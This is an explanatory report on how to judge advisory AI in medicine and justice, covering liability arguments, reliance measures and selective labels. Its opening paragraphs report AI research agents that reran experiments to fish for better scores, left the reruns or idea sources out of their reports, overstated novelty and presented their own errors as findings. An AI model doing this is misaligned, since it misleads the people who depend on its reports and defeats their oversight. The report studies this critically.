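The models' reports were more favorable. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good ones. Results vary from run to run by chance, so this makes a useless method look useful. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will average nearly 2 points above the method's true score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in its report only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol left them out of its report. Both models also described the methods as newer than they were.

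Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and it makes no difference to someone reading the agents' reports. Most of what the reports contained wasn't strictly untrue. The problem was what they omitted, which a reader can't find by checking each sentence. Epoch's researchers found the omissions by going through the runs and transcripts. They tested only one task, so the results don't show how often agents do this in general.

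Newer models scored higher but didn't disclose more. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without disclosing where the idea came from.

Kirgis and colleagues got a different result. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded what the agent wrote.

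The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided. They searched the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signals exist.

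Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce every result. Epoch had given its models a score to beat, which may have encouraged them to inflate their results, but the models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess. An honest report can still describe bad research. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments, and they cited the most lenient reviewer's approval in their final reports.

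The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. It covered two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar problems, so the fault is less likely to lie in one model or its software. Even specialists predicted some of the results badly. Before seeing them, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve.

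Kirgis and colleagues report in their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), that their team spent over 100 hours checking the agents' logs. Few users of a research assistant will spend anything like that long checking one answer.

### Why a wrong summary is harder to detect than failing code

Users get an error message when a program crashes, but a research summary that leaves out the most important study reads as smoothly as one that includes it.

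Some errors in a summary are easier to find than others. Suppose an assistant summarises 30 studies of a drug. If it invents one, a reader can search for the title and find nothing. If it cites a real study for something the study doesn't show, the reader has to read and understand the paper to notice. If it leaves out three studies that found serious side effects, the reader has to repeat the literature search that the assistant was supposed to save them.

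People don't reliably catch even errors that are easy to check, such as fabricated citations. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked more than 4,800 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. It reported at least 100 fabricated citations in about 50 of them, roughly 1%. Several reviewers had read each of these papers, and anybody could have looked up the references. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and a fabricated citation doesn't mean that a paper's results are wrong. The count covers only accepted papers, so it isn't an error rate for any assistant. Nobody has a comparable count of real citations that don't support the claim beside them, which would probably matter more.

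Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The physicians in the earlier experiments also followed wrong advice on cases within their own field. People often ask for a research summary because the field is unfamiliar to them, which makes mistakes even harder to spot.

Code is not always easier to check than research. Code can give wrong results for years without crashing, as happened with the swapped formulas in OXREC, and some research is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. In practice, it matters more whether something outside the assistant will reveal an error than whether the output is code or research. For most summaries, nothing does until somebody acts on them.

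### What developers publish and what deployers measure

Developers test their models even though they call the outputs advisory. OpenAI reports results on a range of public and internal benchmarks with each release, and its audit of SWE-Bench Pro found faults in a test that people use to judge its own products. System cards also cover risks such as misuse and misbehaviour by agents. Hospitals buying a sepsis alert often get less documentation than this.

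But a system card describes how a model performs on the developer's tasks, while customers use a product for their own tasks. The developer also chooses what the card includes, as the missing claim about Sol's training work illustrates. Product documents can contain less. In the card for its agents, GitHub states that it has evaluated the cloud agent and Copilot CLI in various programming languages. But the card's "Performance" section only explains step by step how each product handles a request, and gives no error rate. A software company that wanted to know how often Copilot's cloud agent introduces bugs into code like its own would have to find out for itself.

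In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

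GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their limits on output length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the summary could easily have missed the error and repeated the finding in good faith.

In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the newest two, met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch specializes in measuring AI, so most companies would find it harder to design such a test. Such a test also takes more staff time than running a ready-made benchmark. But the results can justify less checking as well as more. Epoch dropped basic charts from its October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly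 automate making them.

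## What are the arguments for lighter duties on advisory systems?

Epoch could spend less time checking basic charts because it had already tested how well the models made them. Most arguments for lighter duties would excuse developers and deployers before anyone has done such a test. They can be arguments against prior approval, against measurement, or against both. Prior approval means that a developer can't release a system until a regulator or another outside body agrees. Measurement means finding out how often the system is right. A law can require measurement without prior approval, as California does for pretrial risk scores.

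### Professionals already answer for their decisions

If a doctor harms a patient by following bad advice, the patient can sue and the state medical board can take away the doctor's licence, wherever the advice came from. Extra duties on the software would add cost but little protection. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), physicians are "ultimately responsible" for their use of AI and should be able to justify following or rejecting its advice. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer quoted in Payne's *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (2024), says Congress exempted decision support software from regulation because the decision was still the physician's and state boards already regulated physicians.

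US product liability law has a related rule, the learned intermediary doctrine. Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products, but the maker of a prescription drug, or of many medical devices, has to warn the doctor instead, and the doctor decides what to tell the patient. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), a California Supreme Court case about an electroshock device, Justice Groban explained that doctors understand the risks better than patients do and can weigh them against a particular patient's needs. If the manufacturer warned the doctor properly and the doctor didn't pass the warning on, the patient has a claim only against the doctor. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, think the doctrine may also protect developers whose AI advises clinicians. It wouldn't protect a developer whose chatbot advises patients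 directly, because no clinician stands in between.

The learned intermediary doctrine doesn't make testing redundant. Manufacturers still have to warn doctors, and in California they can be strictly liable for failing to warn of risks that were "known or knowable" at the time. A developer that has never measured how often its software is wrong can't tell doctors much about that risk. The doctrine also assumes that the doctor is well placed to judge the product. In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, Xu (2026) argues that this assumption fails when a language model supports bad advice with a fluent, invented rationale, which the developer may be better able to detect than a busy clinician.

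Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for measurement. One example is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision published by FindLaw. Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a congenital heart defect. HeartWise entered the results into its software, whose report classed his heart ultrasound as normal. He died less than three weeks after the clinic gave him the results, and an autopsy found a different congenital heart condition. HeartWise's licence left final decisions about patients to the clinic.

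The court held that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's protocols. Sampson's widow hadn't alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence of one. That was one reason her negligence claim against the company failed, though the court let her pursue a fraud claim over how HeartWise had described its product. The software may not have been at fault, since one of her own experts blamed the clinic for using a programme meant for people in their fifties. But a bereaved family would struggle to find out whether a company's protocols are accurate. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, analysed 51 court decisions on injuries involving software and found that plaintiffs who can show the software made an error still struggle unless they can identify a specific design defect. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare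 AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, expects courts' faith in the FDA and in doctors' expertise to prevent some injured patients from recovering any compensation.

The medical profession wants evidence about AI tools even when doctors are accountable for using them. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected to the boards' guidance and called for "shared liability". The AMA later called for "transparent, auditable data" on the safety and efficacy of some clinical AI tools, in a policy reported in Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Even the Federation of State Medical Boards wants continual monitoring and expects doctors to assess how reliable a tool is. Doctors have more need to know a tool's error rate when they are accountable for following its advice.

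### Testing is expensive and delays useful tools

Delay in getting a good tool can harm patients. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) points out that over 40 million people in rural America live where primary care is scarce, and that AI could give a small clinic there something like a specialist's support.

The costs also favour large companies. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* cites industry estimates that a digital health start-up should budget $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security costs, and over $500,000 if its product needs FDA clearance. If clearance costs $500,000, a start-up with five hospital customers has to recover $100,000 from each, while a company with 500 customers has to recover $1,000 from each.

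Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, makes the best-developed case against review in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). He reports that many developers of health records software left out analytical features to avoid triggering FDA regulation. AI is most useful inside the records system, where it can combine scans, lab results and doctors' notes. Gottlieb feared that under the FDA's 2022 guidance, adding an AI tool could turn the whole records system into a medical device. He would exempt tools from premarket review if they add to the information clinicians have and don't diagnose or choose treatments autonomously.

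Gottlieb argues against prior approval but would still require these tools to meet FDA criteria for design and validation before release. The agency would then use evidence from real clinics to verify that the tools improve decisions.

Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) takes a similar view. It describes how a developer might keep a sepsis tool exempt by having it list several treatments in no particular order, instead of giving the patient's risk and recommending antibiotics. It gives percentages for the accuracy and time that clinicians lose as a result, but cites no source. Yet it too proposes that hospitals validate tools locally and that clinicians report incidents, though only under a voluntary scheme.

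Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, wants the FDA to oversee every AI tool used in care. In Craven's *Gottlieb* (2025), a news report, he argues that too little is known about how AI affects medical decisions, and that doctors and patients would trust the tools more if the FDA had reviewed reliable data on them. A council report described in the American Medical Association's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* also finds that AI's full effect on patients' outcomes is still unknown. But FDA clearance doesn't rule out later problems. CPI cites a study of AI devices in which about 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance.

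CPI extends the cost argument to measurement, because monitoring a product after release is also harder for a small company. That is a good reason to make measurement cheaper or share the work, but not to skip it, which could hurt small companies more. Hospitals already tend to take AI tools from the company that supplies their records system, since that is easiest, and a start-up with a better algorithm is unlikely to change their minds unless it can show them results.

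### Textbooks and calculators don't track their accuracy

Advisory systems can be compared to medical textbooks, whose publishers aren't expected to track how many of their readers' patients recover. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which helps doctors who then use their own judgment. Information also has legal protection as speech in the United States. In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha reviewed, a court dismissed claims about an algorithm's design partly because liability could implicate free speech rights.

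Courts have not settled how far this protection covers AI advice. Jamie Lanphear (2026), in a guest post on the Drug and Device Law Blog, describes an approach in which US courts allow claims about software's design or function but dismiss claims about the content it expresses. A federal court ruled in 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim about defective design, but the parties settled before an appeal. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, argue that FDA-regulated software seems to have the status of a medical product. Their argument does not resolve the status of software that the FDA exempts.

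General information differs in practice from advice about one case. Xu uses an invented example about apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The usual dose for people with a common heart rhythm disorder is 5 mg twice a day. The prescribing information recommends 2.5 mg if at least two of these apply: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a creatinine level (a sign of poor kidney function) of at least 1.5 mg/dL. A doctor who reads that rule in a textbook still has to apply it to the patient. In Xu's example, an AI tool recommends 5 mg for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7, and it cites a guideline that doesn't exist to support the dose.

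Every reader of a textbook sees the same rule, so one expert who spots a mistake can get it corrected for all of them. The AI tool's mistake appears in one patient's record, and its advice about the next patient may be right, so someone has to check its advice on many patients to learn how often it gets the dose wrong. Etkin and Joralemon add that chatbots tend to go along with what users suggest, and that lay people can't reliably tell a chatbot's advice from a doctor's.

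The comparison with calculators is harder to dismiss because calculators, like AI systems, give an answer for one person. But fixed, published formulas are easy to test, and researchers do test them. OXREC was essentially a calculator, and it applied the wrong formulas for seven years, so the comparison is a better argument for testing calculators than for exempting AI.

The free speech argument is also weaker against a requirement to measure errors than against a requirement to get approval before publishing. A developer that has to count its software's errors can still publish whatever it likes, while one that needs approval has to wait for it. Requiring the developer to disclose the results would raise a separate question, because the government would be compelling it to speak.

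### General-purpose assistants have no fixed use

A sepsis alert does one job, so its developer knows what to test, whereas people ask ChatGPT about tax, poetry and chest pain. A single accuracy figure across all these subjects would mean very little, because an assistant could be right about 95% of all questions but only 60% of questions about drug interactions (both figures are invented). Developers could not test every use of such a model, and a regulator could not sensibly approve it for all of them.

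An assistant's use becomes much more definite when somebody gives it a specific task. Penda Health had GPT-4o check clinicians' notes, and could then measure the effect on errors. Developers also choose tasks for their models. Lanphear describes a new feature that reviews users' medical records and answers questions about their symptoms and medications, although its developer says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Such a disclaimer doesn't prevent testing. In a study Lanphear cites, researchers gave a recently introduced AI health tool simulated emergencies and found cases where it recommended routine care.

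A developer can also test the questions people ask most often, or those where a wrong answer would do the most harm. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of its answers. In another study, nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers to questions about drugs were incomplete or wrong. ChatGPT reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, and the heart drug verapamil, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. That study dates from 2024 and doesn't describe today's models, but it shows that outsiders can measure how a general-purpose assistant performs in one important use.

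Developers can't track the accuracy of every private conversation because they rarely learn what happened afterward. Requiring them to do so would be unworkable and intrusive.

### Strict rules could push AI use elsewhere

If advisory systems carry the same duties as automated decision systems, a deployer may see less reason to pay a person to make the decision. Strict rules could also leave staff without an approved tool, and they might then consult a chatbot on their own phones, leaving no record. Both arguments rest on predictions about how people would respond.

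Whether deployers would switch to full automation depends on how the law treats it. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues, 2023) reviews proposals to hold the creators of autonomous AI liable for the harm it causes, while keeping clinicians liable when AI only assists them. Such a rule would give developers good reason to keep clinicians involved. US medical boards are also paying more attention to automation. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has set up a working group that will focus on tools with little or no direct physician supervision.

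But some governments are making automation easier. Utah is running a pilot that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions. If a state relaxed its rules on automation while tightening those on advice, the prediction would be much more plausible. Gottlieb and the Reason Foundation describe a different response, in which developers tried to avoid regulation by making their tools less capable.

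Unrecorded use is a more immediate worry, because doctors may use AI on their phones rather than wait a year for the hospital to approve something better. Etkin and Joralemon report an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians in which 29% had never had a patient disclose using AI, while 30% believed that most patients used it. The survey asked about use by patients, not staff, and no rule had given those patients a reason to hide it, but the figures suggest how much AI use can stay out of medical records.

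If burdensome duties lead staff to use unapproved tools, the hospital loses the records it would need to measure anything. This is an argument against any burdensome duty, including a duty to measure. But it doesn't justify having no duties, because a hospital can quickly offer staff an approved tool and record its outputs without giving them much extra work.

### Some advice isn't worth measuring

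Suppose software suggests times for 10,000 appointments a year. It gets 2% of them wrong, and staff catch 90% of the mistakes. That leaves 20 bad appointments, and if each costs €30 to fix, the total is €600 a year. A validation study costing €50,000 would be a waste of money. If the software suggested drug doses and had the same error rates, 20 patients a year would get the wrong dose, and the study would look cheap. (All these figures are invented.)

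The most convincing argument for lighter duties is that scrutiny should depend on how much risk a tool poses, and versions of this argument have wide support. The Federation of State Medical Boards wants scrutiny to increase as a tool's functions come closer to practising medicine. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to adjust their monitoring to how likely errors are, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm they could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The last factor makes sense for a hospital managing its legal risk, but it's a bad basis for public rules because, taken literally, it would mean monitoring a tool less closely if the patients it injured had trouble suing.

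The argument depends on the stakes and on how much effort checking takes, and the word "advisory" describes neither. People can also misjudge how easy checking is. A doctor could look up the apixaban rule in a minute, but may not bother when the tool has already given a convincing reason for the dose. A deployer might simply assume a figure like the 90% in the example, and if staff caught only half the mistakes, five times as many would get through. For appointment times, even that wouldn't justify a large study.

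### Which arguments count against measurement?

| Argument | Against prior approval | Against measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals are accountable | Some force, since boards and courts already supervise them | None, since they need the results to judge the advice |
| Testing is costly | Strong where review delays a useful tool | Supports cheaper or shared measurement |
| Information needs no tracking | Strong for general reference material | Strong for general reference material, weak for advice about one case |
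| Assistants have no fixed use | Strong for the model as a whole | Weak once somebody gives the assistant a job |
| Strict rules push AI use elsewhere | Plausible if approval is slow | Plausible only if measuring is a burden |
| Stakes are low and checking is easy | Strong | Strong |

The accountability argument, the argument that advisory systems have no fixed use, and Gottlieb's version of the cost argument support only an exemption from prior approval. The other three arguments can justify less measurement, or occasionally none, but only for some advisory systems.

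A government can accept the argument against requiring approval without adopting the duties proposed alongside it. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on decision support, as Gottlieb had urged, but it didn't require developers of exempt software to collect evidence from real clinics, which was the other half of his proposal. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that the change makes research on the safety of these tools more necessary than ever.

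## How can the accuracy and effect of advice be measured?

Evaluating an advisory system requires measuring how often the advice is right, how much it changes people's decisions, and whether those changes leave anyone better off. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

Accurate advice can have little influence, as when Penda Health's clinicians left many sound warnings unresolved. People can also follow advice that is wrong. Measuring outcomes alone doesn't show why advice did or didn't help. When a score makes little overall difference, as in Dane County, judges may have ignored good advice, or the effects of good and bad advice may have cancelled each other out.

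Advice can even be accurate and influential without helping anyone, if it predicts the wrong thing. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, review software that assesses lumps in the thyroid gland. Most lumps are benign, and some of the cancers would never become clinically important. Software that finds more of those cancers could lead to more operations without saving any lives. One model they discuss had an AUC of 0.922, against 0.839 for radiologists, but its developers simulated the reduction in biopsies rather than observing it in patients. Li and Wang conclude that such software should be judged by the decisions it changes as well as by its accuracy.

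### How accurate does advice have to be?

Team accuracy depends on how often the advice is right and on what people do with it. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the advice is right. Let *r*₁ be the person's chance of deciding correctly when the advice is right, and *r*₀ the chance when it is wrong. Right advice followed by a correct decision then makes up *a* × *r*₁ of all cases, and wrong advice followed by a correct decision makes up (1 − *a*) × *r*₀. Adding them gives team accuracy:

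*T* = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same breakdown for yes-or-no decisions, where a person decides correctly either by following correct advice or by overriding wrong advice.

If *h* is the person's accuracy without advice, the advice helps when *T* is higher than *h*. Setting the two equal and solving for *a* gives the break-even point:

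*a*\* = (*h* − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases. With advice from software, the doctor is right in 95% of cases when the advice is right and 30% when it is wrong. The advice must then be right in more than (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%, of cases to improve the doctor's accuracy. Software that is right in 75% of cases would slightly reduce it.

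| Accuracy of the advice | Doctor alone | Doctor with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 80% | 88.5% |

Now suppose the software is 90% accurate at one hospital and 70% accurate at another, whose patients differ from those in its training data. The doctors at both hospitals are equally skilled and respond to the software in the same way, but it raises the accuracy of their decisions by 8.5 percentage points at the first and lowers it by 4.5 points at the second. A hospital that hasn't tested the software on its own patients doesn't know whether it is improving or worsening decisions there.

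The doctor with the advice also does slightly worse than the 90% accurate software would do alone. In this example, the doctor and software together do better than either would alone only when the advice is right about 77% to 86% of the time.

The invented 30% for wrong advice is low but plausible. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants corrected wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one. If *r*₀ were 40%, the doctor's break-even point would fall to about 73%.

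### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The comparison between the two hospitals holds *r*₁ and *r*₀ fixed, but they may change with the accuracy of the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly accurate automation and too little on less accurate automation.

If doctors at the 70% hospital noticed the errors and checked more carefully, *r*₀ might rise to 60% while *r*₁ slipped to 90%. Team accuracy would then be 81%, and the advice would no longer do harm. At the 90% hospital, doctors might get used to good advice and stop checking, so that *r*₀ fell to 10%. Their accuracy would still be 86.5%, which looks fine. But if a change in patients then cut the software's accuracy to 70%, the doctors would be right only 69.5% of the time until they noticed, about ten points less often than when they used to work alone.

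The person's own accuracy can change too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the loss of diagnostic skill among the possible long-term effects of relying on AI. If doctors lose skill, *h* falls, and the software will look more helpful even if final decisions have not improved.

A less obvious weakness of the break-even formula is that it uses a single figure for how well people do alone, though they may do better or worse than usual on the cases the software gets wrong. In the radiograph experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people working alone were right about 49% of the time on cases the AI got right, 62% on cases it got wrong, and 52% overall. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they were right 63% of the time when it was right and 57.5% when it was wrong. With 52% as the single figure for people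 working alone, the formula gives an impossible break-even point of about −100%.

The solution is to compare people with themselves on each kind of case. If *G* is the gain in accuracy when the advice is right and *L* is the loss when it is wrong, then

*a*\* = *L* / (*L* + *G*)

For the radiograph experiment, this gives a break-even accuracy of about 26%. The figure is rough because participants gave their first readings image by image and their final ones for a whole examination. The invented doctor gains 15 points and loses 50, which gives 77% again, because that example assumed the doctor was equally good at both kinds of case.

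### How much does advice change a decision?

When the decision is a number, researchers often measure influence by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 20%, the software's estimate is 40%, and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor keeps the original estimate and 1 if the doctor adopts the software's.

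People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice they receive. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets with about 17,000 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. So a vendor's description of a product might change how much weight people give its advice, even if the description is inaccurate.

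*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out problems with the measure. The formula divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate. The result can also be negative if the person moves away from the advice, or above 1 if the person moves past it. Some researchers replace these values with 0 or 1, which can hide strong reactions.

An average weight can also be misleading. If half of a hospital's doctors ignore the software and the other half copy it, the average is 0.5, even though no doctor moved halfway towards the software's estimate. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites earlier research that raised this problem. More fundamentally, the weight of advice doesn't depend on the right answer, so a doctor who moves halfway towards a bad estimate gets the same score as one who moves halfway towards a good one.

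Rosbach and colleagues therefore also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The experts did better overall with the AI, but wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in about 7% of cases. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

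*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures for decisions between fixed options that take account of the right answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep the right answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1.

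The table applies these measures to the 223 dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested on images of skin lesions. It also includes two simpler measures, each of which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found in eight studies. The figures are approximate because they treat every answer as either right or wrong.

| Measure | What it counts | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
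| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's, among all cases | 67% |
| Switch fraction | Answers that changed to match the AI's, among cases where the two disagreed at first | 11% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers that right advice corrected | 10% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that survived wrong advice | 86% |

The 11% switch fraction shows that the dermatologists seldom changed their minds, but not whether they did so at the right times, which Schemmer's measures can show.

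Separating the two measures also helps compare designs. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. When the AI highlighted the words behind its classification, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed, going from 72% to 69%. This suggests that the highlighting didn't just make people more obedient, since they should then also have followed more of the bad advice.

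A perfect score on both measures isn't a realistic target. Suppose software is right 95% of the time, a doctor alone is right 80% of the time, and nothing the doctor can see distinguishes the software's errors from its good advice. The doctor's best policy is to follow the software every time, but that gives a relative self-reliance of 0, which looks like a serious failure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis. It proposes measuring how often people follow advice separately from how well they can tell good advice from bad. A hospital could use that distinction, because telling doctors to be more sceptical won't help if they can't recognise the errors.

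Laboratory studies are also a poor substitute for local figures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of influence

The dermatologists' answers matched the AI's in 64% of cases before they saw its advice and in 67% afterward, so the final match rate alone would overstate the advice's influence.

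Two decision-makers who are usually right will usually agree, even if neither sees the other's answer. If a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and software is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 74% of the questions, with both right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person's first judgment and the advice are the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also holds that such cases can't show whether the person relied on the advice.

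Even agreement with wrong advice doesn't prove that the advice had an influence, because people and software can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only 140 of them, chosen at random.

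| | Suggestions shown | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's | 102 of 140 (73%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's, when the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Physicians who could see the AI's wrong suggestions made the same mistake as the AI 29 times. Physicians who couldn't see the advice made the same mistake as the AI in 40% of such cases. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, which leaves about eight that the advice might have caused. A hospital that looked only at the consultations with visible suggestions might conclude that the advice had caused all 29. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gap between the two groups' rates was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so it could be due to chance.

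The suggestions probably helped overall. Physicians who saw them included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for those who didn't, though their consultations took about 11% longer. Neither group could consult reference works, so the benefit might be smaller in an ordinary clinic. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

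Override rates have the same weakness as agreement. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows its advice equally often. If the person follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. Only four are correct if the person follows all three wrong recommendations and overrides three right ones. At the same override rate, someone who can't tell good advice from bad would be right 58% of the time on average.

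### When the decision hides or changes the outcome

All these measures of accuracy require knowing the right answer, and sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from learning it. Researchers call this selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court that keeps a defendant in jail can't see what the defendant would have done if released.

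Suppose a tool rates 200 defendants as high risk, and judges jail 150 of them. Of the 50 they release, 20 are arrested again. Based on those 50, the rating seems to be right 40% of the time. But if none of the 150 would have been arrested again had they been released, it was right about only 20 of the 200, or 10%. If all of them would have been, it was right about 170, or 85%.

The 50 people whom judges released probably weren't typical of the 200. A judge may have released someone because an employer vouched for them in court, a fact missing from the tool's data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers who have such extra information. In some of these cases, its method gives a range of possible answers. To get a single estimate, researchers must assume, among other things, that people with the same recorded details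 are comparable whether or not the judge released them.

A common correction gives more weight to released people who resemble those in jail. This can't work for a type of defendant whom judges always jail, because nobody of that type is released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest filling some of the gaps using cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but it would hide any mistake they all make.

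Other fields have the same problem. In child welfare, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for reports that staff decide to investigate. Li and Wang warn that datasets with complete test results may leave out the low-risk thyroid nodules that matter most for avoiding biopsies, since doctors have less reason to test them. Courts can't jail or release people at random to reduce this gap in the data, but a hospital can give a definitive test to a random sample of patients whom the software didn't flag, if the test is safe enough.

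In other cases the outcome is visible, but the decision has changed it. Suppose software flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent 30 of the cases. The records then show 20 cases of sepsis among 100 alerts, a positive predictive value of 20%, although 50 of the alerts were correct. This measured value falls as doctors prevent more cases. If the developer retrained the software on these records, it could start rating patients like the 30 who avoided sepsis as low risk and stop flagging them.

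An evaluator can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing groups of people instead of checking each piece of advice. If a hospital shows alerts for a random half of its patients, it can compare deaths in the two halves without knowing which alerts were right. A court could likewise compare new arrests and days in jail between two random halves of its defendants, including those it never released.

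### From a simple log to a cluster trial

The easiest way to start is to log the person's first judgment, the advice, the final decision and the outcome in each case. From these, a deployer can calculate every quantity in the team accuracy formula and all the measures of reliance. If staff don't have time to record a first judgment in every case, they can do it for a random sample. Without any first judgments, the deployer can still calculate *r*₁, *r*₀ and the accuracy of the advice, but not how well people would have done alone.

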